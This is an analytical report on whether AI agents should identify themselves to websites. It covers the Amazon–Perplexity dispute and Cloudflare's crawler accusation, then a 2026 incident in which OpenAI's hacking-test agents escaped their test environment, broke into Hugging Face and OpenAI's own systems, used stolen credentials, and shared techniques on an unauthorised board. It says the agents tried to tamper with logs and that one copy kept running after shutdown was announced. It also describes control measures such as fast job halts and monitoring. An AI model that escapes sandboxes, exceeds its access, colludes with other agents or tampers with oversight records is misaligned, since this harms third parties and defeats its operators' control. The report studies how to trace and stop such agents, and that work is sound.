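2. The agent does what the customer could do, with the customer's permission.
3. Browsers don't need a site's approval, and many already present themselves as other browsers.
4. A site that can recognise an agent can block it or treat its user worse.
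5. An agent therefore owes a site no more identification than a browser does.

The second step is the weakest. The permission Ruth gives an agent to buy a ticket doesn't cover following instructions hidden on a web page, and the airline cannot tell from her login whether the agent is following her instructions or the hidden ones.

On the third step, Educated Guesswork explains that sites have long used the User-Agent header to withhold features from browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers copy the names of established ones. Chrome's header mentions Mozilla and Safari, and the Vivaldi browser mostly uses Chrome's header unchanged. This explains well why Comet would start out with Chrome's name, but it does not excuse releasing a new version to evade a block, if Amazon's account of August 2025 is accurate. By then, Perplexity knew that Amazon was objecting to the agent, not failing to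 recognise the browser.

Amazon's conduct strongly supports the fourth step. It blocked Comet soon after recognising it, and an agent that identified itself today would probably be blocked too. Perplexity would have had more reason to identify Comet if Amazon had offered it access on reasonable terms.

### Three hard examples

A screen reader reads a page aloud to a blind user and passes on the user's clicks. EFF warns that Amazon's position would let sites forbid screen readers and password managers. A duty to identify could also force people to reveal a disability to every shop they visit. A rule could avoid this by covering only software that chooses actions itself, since a screen reader leaves every choice to its user. But some blind people will prefer an agent that finds the product and fills in the form, and the rule would cover that agent. The label "agent" alone would reveal little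 about them as long as many sighted people used agents too. If the shop then blocked all agents, however, these blind users would lose more than most customers.

**A price-comparison agent.** The case for compulsory identification is weak for agents that only read public pages. Suppose Ruth's agent checks fares on ten airlines' sites without logging in. It can't spend her money or open her account, so the main risk to the sites is heavy traffic, which they can limit without knowing what the visitor is. The danger that sites would discriminate against an identified agent is much greater. EFF lists lawsuits that Southwest, Ryanair and Craigslist brought against services that gathered their listings, and cites an estimate that weakening fare comparison costs US travellers $7.3 billion a year. It also describes how ProPublica's journalists used software posing as an ordinary shopper, the kind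 of anonymous price check that Gillmor feared shops could defeat, to show that Amazon's price rankings hid the best deals from many customers.

**An agent using the customer's own login** can spend money, change the delivery address and read past orders. Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. A tenant who lends a friend a house key usually doesn't have to tell the landlord, but a bank would want to know that the person at the counter is not the account holder. A shop's need to know is somewhere between the two. Identification would also help the customer, who could use the shop's records in a dispute to show which purchases the agent made.

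The case for identification is therefore strongest when an agent is logged in and about to do something costly or hard to undo. Even then, the shop could learn that an agent is acting without learning which company made it. That would make it harder for the shop to favour its own assistant over a rival's, though it could still refuse all agents. A duty to identify would be much fairer if shops were also limited in refusing customers merely for using an agent, but Amazon is asking for the duty without such limits.

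### Cloudflare's accusation

Cloudflare's August 2025 report, which led it to delist Perplexity's crawler, concerned Perplexity's search service, not Comet. Cloudflare had registered new domains and used robots.txt to tell all bots to stay away. When it then asked Perplexity about the sites, it got detailed answers. Cloudflare also counted three to six million requests a day from the crawler when it was disguised as Chrome and using IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges.

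Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase, the remote-browser company, for Perplexity's. It also argued that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it is different from crawling the web to build a collection. The first point, if true, undermines the traffic figures but doesn't explain the answers about the test sites. The second is a reasonable distinction, but it doesn't explain why software fetching a page for a user would need to look like Chrome. Google draws a similar distinction for Google-Agent and still puts the agent's name in the header.

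Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the result, but it was not the first to accuse Perplexity. In *Perplexity AI Is Lying about Their User Agent*, Knight had already found that Perplexity loaded pages without its declared user agent and from IP addresses it had not published.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would be harder to apply to this service, because the pages go to servers used by Perplexity and not to the user's computer. But EFF points out that the same court held in 2022 that the CFAA's ban on access "without authorization" does not apply to public web pages.

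### What the law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with "natural persons" to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Ruth's operator must make this clear to Ruth, and also to hotel staff if its agent is built to message them. Neither the airline nor its server is a natural person, so the article does not require an agent to identify itself when it loads a page or submits a form.

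California's bot law, in force since 2019, has a different gap. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and encourage a sale or influence a vote. It defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all or nearly all automated, so a customer's own account that an agent uses now and then would not normally count as one.

Neither law gives Amazon what it wants, and McCarthy mentions no statute or 2026 bill that would make agents identify themselves to websites. Amazon's demand rests on its Conditions of Use. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that the rules for agents in those conditions are addressed to Amazon's users, not to companies like Perplexity. Amazon could close the accounts of customers who use Comet, or even sue them, but it would be punishing the people it wants to sell to.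 To win against Perplexity, it would have to show more, for instance that Perplexity had accepted the conditions itself or had wrongfully led customers to break them.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, sees a drawback in leaving the matter to contracts. If every site writes its own rules about software, people could face serious legal claims for failing to check each site's terms. He also asks why the law should not back a site owner who has clearly said no, and he expects no easy answer.

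## Tracing and stopping agents that caused harm in 2026

Amazon knew which company's agent was in its store and could take that company to court. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, did not know whose agents broke into its systems in July 2026. They turned out to be OpenAI's, and they were not acting on any customer's request. OpenAI had been testing how well some of its models could hack, and the agents got out of the test environment and looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face.

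### How Hugging Face learned whose agents they were

The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and contained it without learning who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, blamed an autonomous AI system and said the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. Its staff had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events but still couldn't tell whether the attacker was using a company's hosted model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

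OpenAI sets out what happened next in its technical report on the incident:

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems, and it starts stopping the tests |
| 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the two companies find that they are investigating the same incident |
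| 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Stolen credentials linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff found the credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked for help revoking them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first got in.

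OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It said it was notifying the services' owners, some of whom may have had no other way to find out.

OpenAI itself could have acted sooner. On June 27, staff traced an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's internal network to one of the hacking tests, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but testing resumed two days later. In both cases OpenAI had identified the agents but underestimated what they might do next.

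### Three acts called shutdown

"Shutting down" an agent can mean that a site refuses it, that someone withdraws its credential everywhere, or that its operator halts the program. Something close to each happened in this case:

| Act | What happened | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| A site refuses the agent | Hugging Face closed the way in, revoked stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines | OpenAI's tests, including agents that attacked OpenAI's own systems on July 19 |
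| Someone withdraws a credential | OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on July 5 | The tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again on July 8 |
| The operator halts the program | OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19 | Other versions of the models, one of which OpenAI did not find and stop until July 29 |

Hugging Face could refuse the agents without knowing whose they were. This protected its own systems but nobody else's.

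These agents had no credential that every service recognised, so revoking one could not have shut them out everywhere. They used other people's credentials, including those of 14 Hugging Face users whose access tokens had been exposed in a public dataset. By July 19, agents could also issue themselves new administrator credentials on an OpenAI server. Revoking a credential, like removing a key from a directory, doesn't stop the program from running.

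Only OpenAI could halt the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's cloud services. By the next day, OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test. On July 23, staff reported that they had shut down every job using the family of research models involved, but six days later they found another version still running.

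That last discovery is a good argument for identifying instances, because an operator can't stop a copy it has lost track of. But the operator needs the identifiers for its own records, and a website may never need to see them.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board between July 7 and July 13. Stopping a single agent would have achieved little, because agents posted credentials and techniques on the board that others could use to continue its work. Chan and colleagues proposed instance IDs partly so that an operator could stop one agent without disturbing the rest, but in this case OpenAI had to stop them all.

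### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI has since built a faster way to halt its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, covers safeguards from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place without internet access, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

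Staff can also stop a job themselves. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. Once someone decides to stop or pause a job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

If Control Room fails, the models' output stops. Under Web Bot Auth, by contrast, sites keep an operator's keys during an outage. OpenAI can use the stricter rule because an outage interrupts only its own research.

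Control Room's 35 seconds start only when someone decides to act. According to its technical report, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Halting a job could therefore take about an hour from detection, and Control Room accounts for about 1% of that time.

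If the 17,000 events Hugging Face recorded were spread evenly over three days, the agents would have taken about two actions in 35 seconds and nearly 240 in an hour. Still, they needed almost 13 hours to go from their first commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of servers, so stopping them within an hour would have prevented much of the damage.

The new rule for severe alerts may matter more than the speed of the switch. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need evidence that continuing was safe. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch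 an unfamiliar one.

Control Room covers research computers, so the 35-second figure doesn't apply to customers' agents such as Ruth's. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI also monitors most external uses of its models. But if the airline complained about Ruth's agent, the operator could take far longer than 35 seconds to act.

### Whether signed requests would have helped Hugging Face

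Nobody can rerun the incident with signed requests, so what follows is inference from the timeline.

At best, signatures could have saved about a week. Suppose OpenAI's network equipment had signed every request leaving its test computers, which wouldn't have required the agents' cooperation. Hugging Face could then have called OpenAI as soon as it noticed the intrusion, in the week of July 13, instead of waiting for OpenAI to call on July 20. That would have given OpenAI a strong reason to stop its tests before July 19, when agents attacked OpenAI's own systems.

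Signing might not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents' requests would probably have arrived without OpenAI's signature. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, so OpenAI had no reason to set up signing for them. They also sent much of their traffic through other companies' services, which don't normally carry over the original signature when they make a new request on an agent's behalf. Hugging Face could have refused all unsigned requests, but that would have shut out most of its legitimate users.

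Signatures might even have pointed to the wrong party. The agents were already using other people's access tokens, and on one of OpenAI's servers they stole a key for signing administrator credentials. If they had also found a key for signing web requests, they could have used it, and Hugging Face might have blamed the key's owner.

The case against signatures seems stronger for this incident, since a simpler step might have saved more time. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in contact on July 17. If Hugging Face had found the name of the OpenAI server by then and mentioned it, the companies might have made the connection three days earlier. Signatures would be more useful if the harm came from a public product such as ChatGPT agent, which already signs its requests, because the site could then contact OpenAI the same day.

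Proof of identity could have helped Hugging Face in another way. When its staff first asked hosted AI models to analyse the attack records, the providers' safety filters, which couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, blocked the requests. Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. OpenAI later admitted the company to its trusted access programme for security work. If Hugging Face had been in such a programme from the start, it might not have needed to switch.

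### Holding OpenAI responsible

After OpenAI came forward, nobody needed a signature to establish whose agents they were, but it was still unsettled what OpenAI should be held responsible for. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its report to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. That claim concerns how OpenAI ran its tests.

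Outsiders also needed OpenAI's cooperation to find out what the agents had done. Hugging Face's own logs could show what the agents did there, but not what they had done inside OpenAI beforehand or why. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the investigators' report, says three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Two were from METR and one, Greenblatt, was from Redwood Research. Both organizations study risks from AI. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the records its monitors use.

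### An attack by an agent with an unknown operator

In February 2026, an agent whose operator was then unknown published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who maintains open-source software. The target of such an attack has no server logs to search and can't stop the agent. The platform hosting the attack could delete it and close the agent's account without knowing who ran the agent, but the agent could then publish the same thing somewhere else.

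This is again an inference, but signed requests might have helped if the platform had accepted posts from agents only after verifying who was behind the signature. The platform could then have forwarded a complaint to the operator or disclosed the operator's name to a court. Even a signature from an unfamiliar domain might have included a contact address.

But people who read a post cannot see the signature on the web request that submitted it. The platform can, so Shambaugh would have needed its help to learn even the domain name. An operator who wanted to stay hidden could also have used a new domain or not signed at all.

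Signatures alone would therefore probably have changed little. A requirement to verify operators could have done more, but the platform would first have had to recognise which accounts agents were using. If it had instead asked everyone for identification, human contributors would have lost their anonymity.

### Open-weight agents whose operators hide

If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had used an open-weight model and belonged to a criminal, Hugging Face could have contained the intrusion in the same way, but nobody would have called on July 20 to help explain it. Police would have had to try to trace the operator through payments, rented computers and network addresses, and might never have succeeded.

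Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers for its investigation, which kept its data private and meant that no AI company could block its work. Criminals can also run models on their own computers, which makes such agents hard to stop. OpenAI could restrict access to the weights of its research model after the incident, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies.

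If the criminal rents computers, the company that owns them may be able to stop the agent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require security measures from several groups, including inference providers, which host and run AI models for others. This requirement could give victims someone to contact when the operator is hiding. It could also impose costs on companies that host open-weight models in competition with OpenAI, so OpenAI has a commercial interest in the proposal. The provider would still need to work out which customer's agent was responsible, which is hard if the agent sends its traffic through other services. Victims would have no provider to contact if the criminal owned the hardware.

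The argument for signatures here is that they can help a site even if they never lead to the criminal. If most honest agents signed their requests, a site could limit what unsigned software may do, for example by requiring a person to approve a dataset before the site's servers processed it. The criminal's agent would then have fewer chances to do harm.

The argument against this is that the more a site trusts signed requests, the more valuable a stolen signing key becomes to criminals. The extra limits would also restrict people who run open-weight agents for harmless purposes, unless they could sign requests easily.

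Signatures seem likely to make attacks by hidden operators somewhat harder but not to stop the agents. Sites would still have to protect themselves, and some defenses don't depend on identifying agents. In July, for instance, OpenAI's agents relied partly on passwords and tokens that were already exposed on the public internet. Those credentials would have been useless to any agent, whoever operated it, if their owners or the services had found and cancelled them earlier.
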